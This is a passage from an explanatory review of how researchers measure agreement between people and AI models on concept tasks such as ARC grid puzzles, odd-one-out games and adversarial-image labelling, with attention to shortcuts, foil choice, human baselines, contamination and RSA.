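| Blue, blue, yellow, orange, orange | 1 1 4 7 7 | Yellow (4) | Yellow (4) |
| Red, grey, cyan | 2 5 8 | Grey (5) | Grey (5) |
| Cyan, red, grey | 8 2 5 | Red (2) | Grey (5) |

Only the third row distinguishes the two rules. If a puzzle contains no row like it, the answer can't show which rule the solver used.

### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

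Beger and colleagues asked three models from 2025 for an answer to each puzzle and the rule behind it. The researchers labelled a rule "intended" if it captured the designers' concept, "unintended" if it fitted the examples some other way, and "incorrect" if it didn't fit the examples. When four of the researchers labelled the same 192 rules independently, they agreed 85% of the time on average (kappa = 0.70).

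The human answers and rules came from the study by Moskvichev and colleagues, in which participants saw pictures and drew their answers in an editor. The models received the grids as rows of numbers or as images, and in some tests they could write and run Python code. The table shows how many of the 480 answers were right on the first attempt, with the models set to medium reasoning effort.

| Solver | Numbers | Numbers and Python | Images | Images and Python |
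|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | Not tested | 73% | Not tested |

Claude lost many points for formatting errors, such as misplaced commas. Accepting grids with these errors would raise its score on numbers from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the same as people's.

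People also do much better with more attempts. Moskvichev and colleagues allowed them three, and average accuracy across the 16 concepts was about 91%. Beger and colleagues ran o3 three times on a subset of 48 test grids, and judging by their figures, at least one run was right on 81% to 85% of them. The comparison is rough, because o3 worked only on the subset and wasn't told when an earlier attempt had failed. But o3's first-attempt lead over people would probably disappear if both had three attempts.

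The rules behind correct answers differed more than the scores. The models' figures here are for number grids with Python.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on number grids can make models look better at human-like abstraction than they are.

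Some of the unintended rules would be very hard to catch from answers alone. One puzzle shows a pile of overlapping shapes, and the solver has to find the one at the bottom. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works because the other shapes cover parts of the bottom one. This rule gives the right answer for every example and all three test grids, although it doesn't involve depth. In another puzzle, the only plausible answers were a cyan line at the top or one on the right, so a solver that noticed this could guess correctly half the time.

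People's rules were also more likely to mention objects, shapes or lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows, columns and values. The difference held even for unintended and incorrect rules. Beger and colleagues chose which words to look for after reading the rules, and they call this analysis preliminary.

### How firm the comparison with people is

People and o3 stated the intended rule for almost the same share of their correct answers (74.0% and 72.7%). People gave an unintended or incorrect rule for 7% of their correct answers and o3 for 27%, but the size of this gap depends on the 18.8% of human rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these people had used unintended or incorrect rules, the human figure would be 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, since they had all solved the puzzle and may have just explained it badly. Excluding the unclassified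 rules gives about 9%, which is probably closer to the truth.

The human data also contain no rules for wrong answers, because the original study asked people to explain only their correct answers. Across all 480 answers, o3 stated the intended rule about 57% of the time. People could have found it anywhere from 54% to 95% of the time, depending on what rules they had in mind when they answered incorrectly or gave explanations that were not classified. If the unclassified rules resembled the classified ones, the minimum would rise to about 67%.

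Other studies of ARC suggest what people are thinking when they get a puzzle wrong. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports that human errors often follow from plausible guesses about the rule. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) used a program-writing system to find rules that would produce people's wrong answers, and these were often simpler than the correct rule. Some of o3's unintended rules were more complicated than the correct rule. For example, to extract one copy of a repeating pattern, o3 proposed a five-step procedure that deleted the background and searched each row for its shortest repeating unit.

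The difference in format is harder to dismiss. People saw colours, which have no numerical order, so they couldn't use many of the models' shortcuts. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, but nobody has tested this.

Number codes can't fully explain why o3 gave unintended or incorrect rules. When it received images and could use Python, it still gave such rules for 30% of its correct answers. It may have used Python to turn the images into numbers first, but some of its shortcuts, such as counting colours, would work just as well on an image.

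Beger and colleagues also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, depends on the usual digit codes. They replaced the digits 0 to 9 with symbols such as "!" and "&" in ordinary ARC puzzles, which leaves every intended rule unchanged. Average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the original set, ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles has made models too dependent on the digits. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder to keep track of in a long grid, which could explain the drop without numerical shortcuts. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without the digits.

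### Finding the rule but getting the grid wrong

When the puzzles are shown as images, the models score lower on their answers than on their rules. The percentages in this table are shares of all 480 test grids, for models with Python. The rule figures for number grids are calculated from the published breakdown.

| Model and input | Correct answer | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 75.6% | 57% |
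| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 55.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 60.4% | 46% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

The gap was larger without Python. O3 answered 5.6% of the image puzzles correctly but, by the same calculation, stated the intended rule for about 30%.

Many failures came from perception. The models misjudged the size of a grid, placed an object one square off or confused two colours. Beger and colleagues found such visual errors in 49% of o3's answers to image puzzles, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 most, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to locate the squares.

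On the number grids, Claude stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, although its accuracy was about 20 points lower.

Writing out a large grid may also be harder for a model than for a person. Some participants mentioned the editor's "Copy" button in their rules, so people could apparently copy the input and change a few squares, whereas the models had to produce every number. On "clean up" puzzles, where most of the input reappears in the answer, people scored 89%, while o3 scored 47% with number grids and Python. On "count" puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61%.

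### What a stated rule reveals

A model could find an answer one way and describe another. To check this, Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid the model gave as its answer. The two matched in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the type of input, whether or not the answer was correct.

A match between a model's stated rule and its answer is most informative when the answer is wrong. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave a wrong answer on the test grid, so Gemini evidently wasn't just describing the intended rule in strange language. About half of o3's wrong answers on number grids came with unintended rules of this kind.

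The check cannot distinguish between two rules that predict the same grid, as with the middle colour. A model might also settle on a grid first and then look for a rule that fits it. A better check is to have the model state its rule, then give it new grids on which that rule and the intended one lead to different answers.

The rule can also change from one run to the next. In three runs on 48 test grids, each model's overall rates were stable, but its rule got the same label all three times on only 54% to 56% of the grids. For o3, two runs got the same label 68% of the time, compared with an expected 47% if the labels were unrelated to the puzzle (a kappa of about 0.4). Some of this variation may come from the labelling, since the researchers agreed on labels only 85% of the time. Claude's strange rule for the middle colour comes from one run, so it may not be how Claude usually solves the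 puzzle.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether newer models could use a rule in other ways. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a pair of its own
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an answer to a possible input

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way. The five models in the study, which also included Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that passes each of five unrelated tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. But the ranking also changed. Kimi solved fewer puzzles than MiniMax in the ordinary way (63% against 73%) but passed all five tests more often (39% against 21%).

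Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models often contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed, because any wrong answer must disagree with a program that captures the true rule. The more useful number is how often a model with a correct program gives a wrong answer on another test.

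Another of their experiments suggests that much of the inconsistency is ordinary variation between runs. They retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Changing the type of question therefore added only about five percentage points. No group of ordinary participants took the five tests, so it isn't known how consistent people would be.

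### The strongest current systems

Accuracy on these puzzles has risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition. According to Faisal (2026), the winner of the next competition, *ARC Prize 2026*, scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step inspects and revises the results. Testing a program on a puzzle's examples eliminates rules that don't fit, but Claude's rule for the middle colour fits every example and would pass.

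The newest set, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the fixed examples with what ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls novel interactive environments, where the player has to discover the rules by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test setup. Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% in the same setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a different setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

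Current systems are much better at these tasks than o3 was. But the scores only count solved puzzles and games, so they don't show whether the newer systems rely on unintended rules less often. Repeating the rule labelling with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on ConceptARC would be a fairly small project.

### New puzzles for the same concepts

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Each puzzle combines a layout (the objects in the grid), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (what to do to them). For example, colouring the objects inside a rectangle green makes an "inside and outside" puzzle, and changing the selector to the objects above another object makes it an "above and below" puzzle.

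The resulting collection, ConceptARC-100, has 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each concept. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. Reviewers checked every puzzle and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. Someone who didn't know the intended concepts chose the right concept from the list for 96.75% of the puzzles.

The team tested only openly available models, using number grids. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5% of test grids correct. It had scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC, and the drop was very uneven.

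| Concept | Original puzzles | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 97.8% | 83.3% |
| Extend to boundary | 94.4% | 80.7% |
| Above and below | 93.3% | 73.4% |
| Order | 73.3% | 40.3% |
| Same and different | 95.6% | 36.3% |
| Count | 91.1% | 33.3% |

Mondorf and colleagues consider the new puzzles no harder than the old ones and suspect that some models had already seen the old ones. Earlier exposure could explain a general drop, but it should have helped with "center" as well as "count". The new "count" puzzles also lay coloured stripes over the original grid, whereas the old ones usually show the count as separate bars. Either the new display is harder to work out, or the model's skill at counting depended on the old one. Testing people on both sets would help to tell which, because people who can count should do nearly as well on the new set unless its puzzles are harder.

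Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. Mondorf and colleagues interpret this gap as a failure to apply a rule consistently. But a solver that has the right rule can still slip, and one that makes a mistake on 10% of grids will get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). So the model didn't necessarily lack the rule in the three quarters of puzzles it failed to solve completely. Asking it to state its rule, as Beger and colleagues did, would help to separate slips from misunderstandings.

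VARC, a much smaller network with about 18 million parameters, was trained from scratch on the puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4% right and fully solved 58.3% of the puzzles, more than any of the language models, which had seen only three examples per puzzle.

### Looking for the concept inside the model

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how models represent the puzzles internally. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that works like an embedding. The team recorded these numbers just after the model read the third example, then averaged them over eight sets of examples for the same puzzle.

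They then took one puzzle, a second with the same label and a third with a different label, and checked whether the first was closer to the second than to the third. If the label is unrelated to how the model arranges the puzzles, it will be closer to the second 50% of the time. The figures below are for Qwen3.5-27B at the layer where grouping by action was strongest.

| Label | How often the puzzle with the same label is closer |
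|---|---|
| Action, such as recolouring or moving | 73.4% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector | 57.7% |

Puzzles that require moving an object therefore tend to lie close together, even if one is about "above and below" and another about "inside and outside". Simple visual similarity doesn't explain much of this. When the team compared only puzzles with the same layout and similar-looking grids, the figure for actions fell to 71.6%. Using visual measurements of the grids instead of the model's internal numbers gave 60.0%.

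The designers' concepts are present, since 64.5% is well above chance. But half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "extend to boundary", are actions, so the concept and action labels overlap. The selector is a better test for "inside" or "above", and its score was the lowest of the four. VARC also grouped puzzles more by action, but within its cluster of puzzles about expanding an object's edges, those about objects inside something were separate from those about objects outside. The spatial concepts appear there as a finer division within an action.

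Mondorf and colleagues note that their evidence is only correlational, so a model may group puzzles by action without using the grouping to solve them. They suggest testing this by shifting the model's internal representation of a puzzle towards a different cluster, such as "move", and checking whether the model starts moving objects that it should recolour.

The grouping also does not show that models organise the puzzles differently from people. The person who recognised almost all the intended concepts chose from a list of them. Without the list, people might also put all the "move" puzzles together. An odd-one-out game with three puzzles in place of three photographs would test this, and researchers could compare people's choices directly with the distances between puzzles inside the model.

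## How test conditions change the measured agreement

A model's agreement with people depends partly on how researchers set up the game. This table lists one study of each kind to show how much the designs vary.

| Study | What each side receives | Answer key | Chance level | Participants | What the study compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words and shapes (Kouwenhoven and colleagues) | CLIP: written words and shapes; people in earlier studies: often recorded words and shapes | The usual human match | 25% for both shapes of a pair | Two versions of CLIP; people from earlier studies | Choices |
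| Invented words and drawings (Illion and colleagues) | The same words and images | The creator's pairing | 10% | 25 people; 15 runs of each of two models | Scores |
| Odd one out (Du and colleagues) | People and Gemini: photographs; ChatGPT: names and definitions | None | 33% | 12,340 people; two main models | Structure |
| Reference games (Jones and colleagues) | The same 10 tangrams | The director's target | 10% | Pairs of players | Scores and wording |
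| Clue games (Gevers and Daelemans) | People: icons; models: words for the icons | The hidden concept | Close to 0% | Players in recorded games; seven models | Scores |
| New names (Tür and colleagues) | The same two images and question | None | Not applicable | 30 people; five models | Ratings |
| Rule puzzles (Beger and colleagues) | People: coloured grids; models: numbers or images | The designer's grid | Close to 0% | People from an earlier study; three models | Scores and stated rules |

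People and all the models received the same material in only three of these studies. In the other four, differences in the material may explain some of the gap between people and models.

### The choice of foils

Researchers can raise or lower the measured agreement between humans and AI just by changing the incorrect answer choices. A dispute about adversarial images, pictures designed to make an image classifier give a wrong answer, shows how large this effect can be.

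Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 odd patterns that the classifier AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. For each pattern, people saw AlexNet's label and one taken at random from the other patterns, and guessed which was AlexNet's. They were right 74% of the time. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a better guide to machine errors than researchers had assumed.

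A player can reach that score while knowing very little. Suppose a player can tell from the colours that half of the 48 labels are wrong, but can only guess among the other 24. A random foil is one of the eliminated labels about half the time, so this player scores about 76% with two options. With all 48 labels on the screen, the same player scores about 4%.

Zhou and Firestone recognised that people might call an orange-yellow blob a "bagel" instead of a "pinwheel" only because bagels are that colour. They therefore ran another version in which the alternative label was the machine's second choice, such as "pretzel", and agreement fell to 62%.

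In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used harder foils. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. One pattern, which the machine called a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve. Its foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also explain the curve. A second group saw the same ten patterns with random foils.

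The chance levels differ, so the last column shows what fraction of the distance from chance to perfect agreement each result covers, calculated as (agreement − chance) / (100% − chance).

| Labels offered | Patterns | Agreement with the machine | Chance level | Distance from chance to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label and one random label | 48 | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Machine's first and second choices | 48 | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
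| Machine's label and three random labels | 10 | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Machine's label and three similar labels | 10 | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |
| All 48 labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |

Dujmović and colleagues also objected to how Zhou and Firestone summarised the version with 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of people agreed with the machine at above-chance rates. But someone could count as agreeing after matching the machine on only two of the 48 patterns, and a group answering at random would show 45% agreement by this method. Across two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half of the patterns or more.

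Dujmović and colleagues chose the similar foils by their own judgment. If they looked for labels that fitted a pattern as well as the machine's label did, they were bound to find low agreement. A fairer test would ask a separate group to name each pattern freely, use their most common answers as foils, and report the results beside those for random foils. Even so, the critique shows that the original 74% depended heavily on easy alternatives.

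Later work on ordinary photographs found more agreement between people and machines. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that small changes of the kind that mislead machines also affect people. Whether people can interpret meaningless patterns as the machine does is a separate question.

The number of wrong options may matter less than how similar they are to the answer. Kang and colleagues reduced questions to two options, then restored the original two to five. With the original options, people's accuracy in the easiest viewing condition fell from 73.6% to 57.8%, but chance also fell, from 50% to about 25%. On a scale where chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, people's accuracy fell only from 47% to 44%, but models in the CLIP family fell to chance.

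### How much people agree with each other

Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, then answered them all again. People repeated their first answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues report an average reliability of only 50% between people, which they take to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree.

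That can't be quite right. If a share p of people picks one of two options, the chance that two random people agree is

p² + (1 − p)²

which is never below 50%. If 70% choose the penguin, for example, two people agree 58% of the time. Yet the reported reliability for some concepts is as low as 33%, so it can't be a simple rate of agreement. If it is a chance-corrected measure like kappa, an average of 50% would correspond to two people agreeing on roughly 75% of questions.

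The way people's answers cluster is stronger evidence for variation. Marti and colleagues grouped people who answered in similar ways, using a statistical model that allowed for people sometimes changing their answers. They found 5 to 13 groups per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. Using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, they concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population.

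Some of these groups may share the same concepts. One person may group a penguin with a seal because both live in cold seas, while another may group it with a finch because both are birds, even though each person knows both facts. A model that disagrees with the average person might still agree closely with one of the groups.

A study can ask people some questions twice and report three results on the same scale: how often people agree with themselves, with each other and with the model. Comparing a model with the majority but people with individuals gives the model an advantage, as it did in the AligNet study. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. Researchers can compare both the model and a person left out of the pool with the pooled answer, or treat the model as one more rater and compare it with each person. The paper also reports results separately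 for items with high, partial and low consensus. Low-consensus items made up between 3% and 50% of the three benchmarks it examined.

Three people choosing between two options always produce a majority, even if they flip coins, so a majority doesn't show that people agree. Li and colleagues report a majority answer for 75.7% of their comparisons, but for comparisons with exactly three judges, the kappa among the judges was only 0.077.

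When people are divided, a study can compare the spread of their answers with the model's probabilities. Suppose 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, while a model gives yes a probability of 95%. The model favors the majority answer, but its probability is 35 percentage points higher than the share of people who said yes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on tasks where people decide whether a text or picture supports a statement. Every model matched the human spread less well for pictures than for text.

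### When models agree with each other

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether consistent answers from several models are evidence of a correct or human-like answer. Three people and three multimodal models compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images. For each pair, they decided which image more strongly expressed a cultural value, such as individualism, or answered "about the same". The models saw each pair in both left-right orders, and an answer counted only if it did not change with the order, which guards against a model preferring one side.

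| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 54% | 0.30 |
| One model with another | 74% | 0.55 |
| Gemini with the human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Muse with the human majority | 37% | 0.14 |
| Luna with the human majority | 37% | 0.12 |

The models agreed with each other more than people did, but two of them agreed much less with people. Gemini's kappa with people equals the kappa between individual people, but Gemini was compared with a majority, which is easier to match.

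Most of the disagreement was over ties. The human majority answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, the model majority for only five. In the other 30 pairs, most people chose an image, and the model majority chose the same one in 22. A game without the "about the same" option would have hidden the main difference. Readers can see it if the results list how often each side gives each answer, alongside kappa.

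Measured agreement also depends on the question asked. When Lyu and colleagues asked whether an image showed a value at all, instead of which image showed it more strongly, the models' combined answers reached a kappa of 0.65 with the human majority.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found a similar pattern with text. When the open model OLMo 2 32B compared replies to hate speech, it had an average kappa of 0.390 with other models but 0.107 with experts.

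### Which people form the baseline

Measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans researchers ask. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers don't appear to have been careless, because their average ratings were reliable. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the AI judge did. The two groups seem to have valued different things in a summary, a problem that correcting for noise would not have revealed. Detecting it requires reporting the model's agreement with each group and the groups' agreement with each other.

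Many studies don't give enough information to judge the human score. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests with questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for its participants.

Published scores can be hard to reproduce. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, published human accuracy was 98.95%, but people scored 60.6% in the most favourable condition that Kang and colleagues tried. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the original study used all of the test's questions in their original format. The lower score may also reflect a fixed image size that made some details too small to see. Letting people zoom in would show how much of the gap comes from the display.

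*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests related to chemical and biological risks, recommends stating how many people took part, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and any differences between their test and the AI's. It would help to report the same details for guessing games, including how experienced the players were.

### Text, pictures and instructions

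Replacing pictures with text can remove the hardest part of a task for a model, as it did in the grid puzzles, or remove information that people use. In some studies, models don't receive a question. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), like the VGG-16 study, calculates each model's odd one out from that model's representations of the photographs.

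Adding pictures doesn't always make a model's judgments more human-like. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available multimodal models to rate words for concreteness (how much a word refers to something physical) and imagery (how easily it brings a picture to mind). The models rated each word alone and with various pictures. Here are the root mean square errors for Gemma 3 on concreteness, which was rated from 1 to 5. Lower values mean ratings closer to people's.

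| Picture shown with the word | Error for abstract words | Error for concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| Photograph found for a different word | 0.62 | 1.97 |
| Photograph found for the word | 0.95 | 0.62 |

Giving the models a photograph found for the word tended to raise their ratings, which made them more accurate for concrete words but less accurate for abstract ones. Random noise made Gemma less accurate for concrete words and more accurate for abstract ones, probably because it lowered the ratings of all words. The apparent improvement on abstract words therefore doesn't mean that noise helped Gemma understand them.

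On a 1-to-7 imagery scale, photographs raised Gemma's error from 1.66 to 2.67 for words that are hard to picture. Photographs caused no comparable loss of accuracy when 50 people rated words beside either a blank image or a photograph. Telling the models to consider only the text reduced the problem.

The blank, noise and mismatched pictures are useful controls for any game that adds images. If a model's score changes as much with noise as with a relevant picture, the change can't come from what the picture shows. It also matters whether ratings shift up or down, because the same shift can raise agreement on one set of words and lower it on another.

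Training a model on images may change how closely it agrees with people even when the prompt contains no image. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) used prompts without images to compare Llama models trained on images with the text-only models they were built from. The image-trained models gave concreteness ratings closer to people's, but they were also larger and had additional training, so the images may not account for all of their advantage. Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for Qwen2.5. Without a picture, the image-trained Qwen2.5-VL had an error of 0.98 on concreteness, against 0.75 for the text-only Qwen2.5.

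The wording of a prompt or question can change the results a great deal or hardly at all. CLIP's preference between "kiki" and "bouba" reversed with the prompt, but in Zhou and Firestone's test with 48 labels, average agreement was 10.0% when they asked people "What is this?" and 10.1% when they told them to think like a machine. The only way to find out how much wording matters in a given test is to try several wordings with both people and models and report the range of results.

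Clearer instructions can also make models agree with each other without making them more human-like, as *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found when it clarified the scoring criteria for AI judges. Researchers who refine a prompt until their models give consistent answers should therefore test that prompt against people's answers to new items.

### Practice, time limits and feedback

People often improve during an experiment. In earlier results that Bingham cites, the scores of human pairs in a tangram game rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds. A model that sees one description without any history should be compared with the 78%, and a model that has already played five rounds should be compared with the 96%.

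Even without feedback, someone who rates 80 altered objects in a session learns how extreme the changes can be and may adjust their use of the scale. A model that receives each pair in a new conversation can't do this. Running the model with and without its earlier trials in context would show whether this difference affects the measured agreement.

Time limits affect both people's accuracy and how much seeing the question first helps them. Kang and colleagues found that letting people look at the picture for as long as they liked, instead of for 80 milliseconds, raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Showing the question first added another 5.2 points when people had unlimited time, but only 1.8 points when they had 80 milliseconds. On one question, all five people who saw the question first and had unlimited time were right, compared with one of the six who saw the picture briefly and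 the question afterwards.

Viewing time also changed which models seemed to make human-like errors. The errors of CLIP-like models overlapped most with those of people who only glimpsed the picture, though about as much as the models' accuracy would predict. The errors of models that process the image and question together overlapped more, on average, with those of people who had unlimited time, and accuracy alone didn't explain this. Testing only one viewing condition could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which kind of model is closer to people.

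Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like, because this is closest to how models usually take the test. Models that can reason before answering would also be worth testing at several effort settings. GPT-5.2's decline in the basket game, for instance, didn't appear in the few games with reasoning switched on.

The effect of feedback is harder to compare between existing studies because other conditions change with it. As Zeng and colleagues point out, matchers in the GPT-5 tangram game couldn't ask questions, so that game differed from the basket game in more than its feedback. Running one game in four versions, with questions only, feedback only, both or neither, would separate the two effects.

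### Test items in the training data

A model that has seen a test item before may remember the answer. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024) gives an example using a famous poem by Guillaume Apollinaire, in which the words form the shape of the Eiffel Tower. GPT-4o had memorised the French original and claimed that the words formed the Eiffel Tower whatever shape they were laid out in. Testing only the original layout would have suggested that GPT-4o could see the shape.

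Researchers can do the same with guessing games by keeping the familiar part of an item and changing whatever determines the answer. In a bouba-kiki test, they could pair the famous shapes with new words, or the famous words with new shapes. If the model succeeds only with the original combination, it has probably memorized the experiment.

A model trained on published human answers, including the mistakes, can look more human-like when compared with people, just as memorising the answer key makes a model look more accurate on an ordinary test.

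New items alone don't show whether a model is applying a memorised rule, such as extending a new name to objects of similar shape. To test for that, the new set needs some items where people's choices differ from the rule.

If researchers also test people on the old and new items, as the ConceptARC comparison needed, they can adjust for a difference in difficulty:

extra drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (people's old score − people's new score)

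Suppose a model falls from 85% to 60% and people fall from 90% to 80%. The model's extra drop is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points. Some of that could come from a change that is harder for models than for people, such as an unfamiliar grid layout, so the extra drop justifies further investigation but doesn't directly measure memorisation.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a guide to reporting AI tests, includes checks for leaked test items and calls for trying out the test and calibrating baselines before use. When a test compares people with a model, the trial run should include both. If people find the new items much harder, researchers can adjust those items before running the full test on the model.

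## When agreement is evidence of shared concepts

A model that gives the same answers as people may share their concepts. It may also rely on a shortcut, a cue that produces right answers on the test without the concept the test is meant to measure. Agreement is evidence of shared concepts only if the shortcut would have produced less agreement.

### How much one agreement is worth

Suppose that people and a model sort photographs into wolves and dogs, and the model either has people's concept of a wolf or just looks for snow. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. With the concept, the model would agree with people on 90% of ordinary photographs. By looking for snow, it would agree on 60%, because snow is more common in photographs of wolves than of dogs. Each agreement changes the odds between the two explanations:

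new odds = old odds × (probability of agreement with the concept / probability of agreement with the shortcut)

Here the odds are multiplied by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the model has the concept rises from 50% to only 60%.

Now suppose the researchers use wolves on grass and dogs in snow. These photographs are a little harder, so a model with the concept agrees with people 80% of the time, but one that relies on snow agrees 10% of the time. One agreement multiplies the odds that the model has the concept by 8, which raises the probability from 50% to 89%.

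| | Ordinary photographs | Wolves on grass, dogs in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if the model has the concept | 90% | 80% |
| Agreement if the model looks for snow | 60% | 10% |
| One agreement multiplies the odds by | 1.5 | 8 |
| One disagreement multiplies the odds by | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Five agreements on ordinary photographs multiply the odds by about 7.6, and running more trials can raise them further if the trials are independent and the shortcut agrees with people less often. But suppose the model uses some other cue, such as how photographers frame wild animals, that agrees with people on 90% of ordinary photographs. Each agreement then multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay the same however many trials researchers run. Claude's rule for the middle colour in the grid puzzles was a shortcut of this kind, since it fitted every example.

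The calculation also covers only the explanations researchers have thought of, so they have to list the likely shortcuts before they choose the items. For an odd-one-out game, a useful triplet might be a tomato, a lettuce and a red lipstick. A player who groups by colour drops the lettuce, and one who groups by kind drops the lipstick.

### The same similarity structure from different features

Comparing whole similarity structures seems to avoid this problem. Ten categories form 45 pairs, and it seems unlikely that two systems would agree on the similarity of all 45 for different reasons. Researchers usually do this with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures how different the items in each pair are within each system, then correlates those differences across the two systems.

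Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that a high RSA score can come from a shortcut. (Three of the four researchers had also written the critique of the adversarial-image study with easy foils.) They trained one copy of the image classifier VGG-16 on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and another on the same photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a position that gave away the category. The second copy learned to rely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly when it was there and near chance when it wasn't.

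The team had placed the pixels so that categories the ordinary network represented similarly had pixels close together. On photographs with the pixels, the RSA score between the two networks was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the team trained a network with pixel positions unrelated to the ordinary network's similarities.

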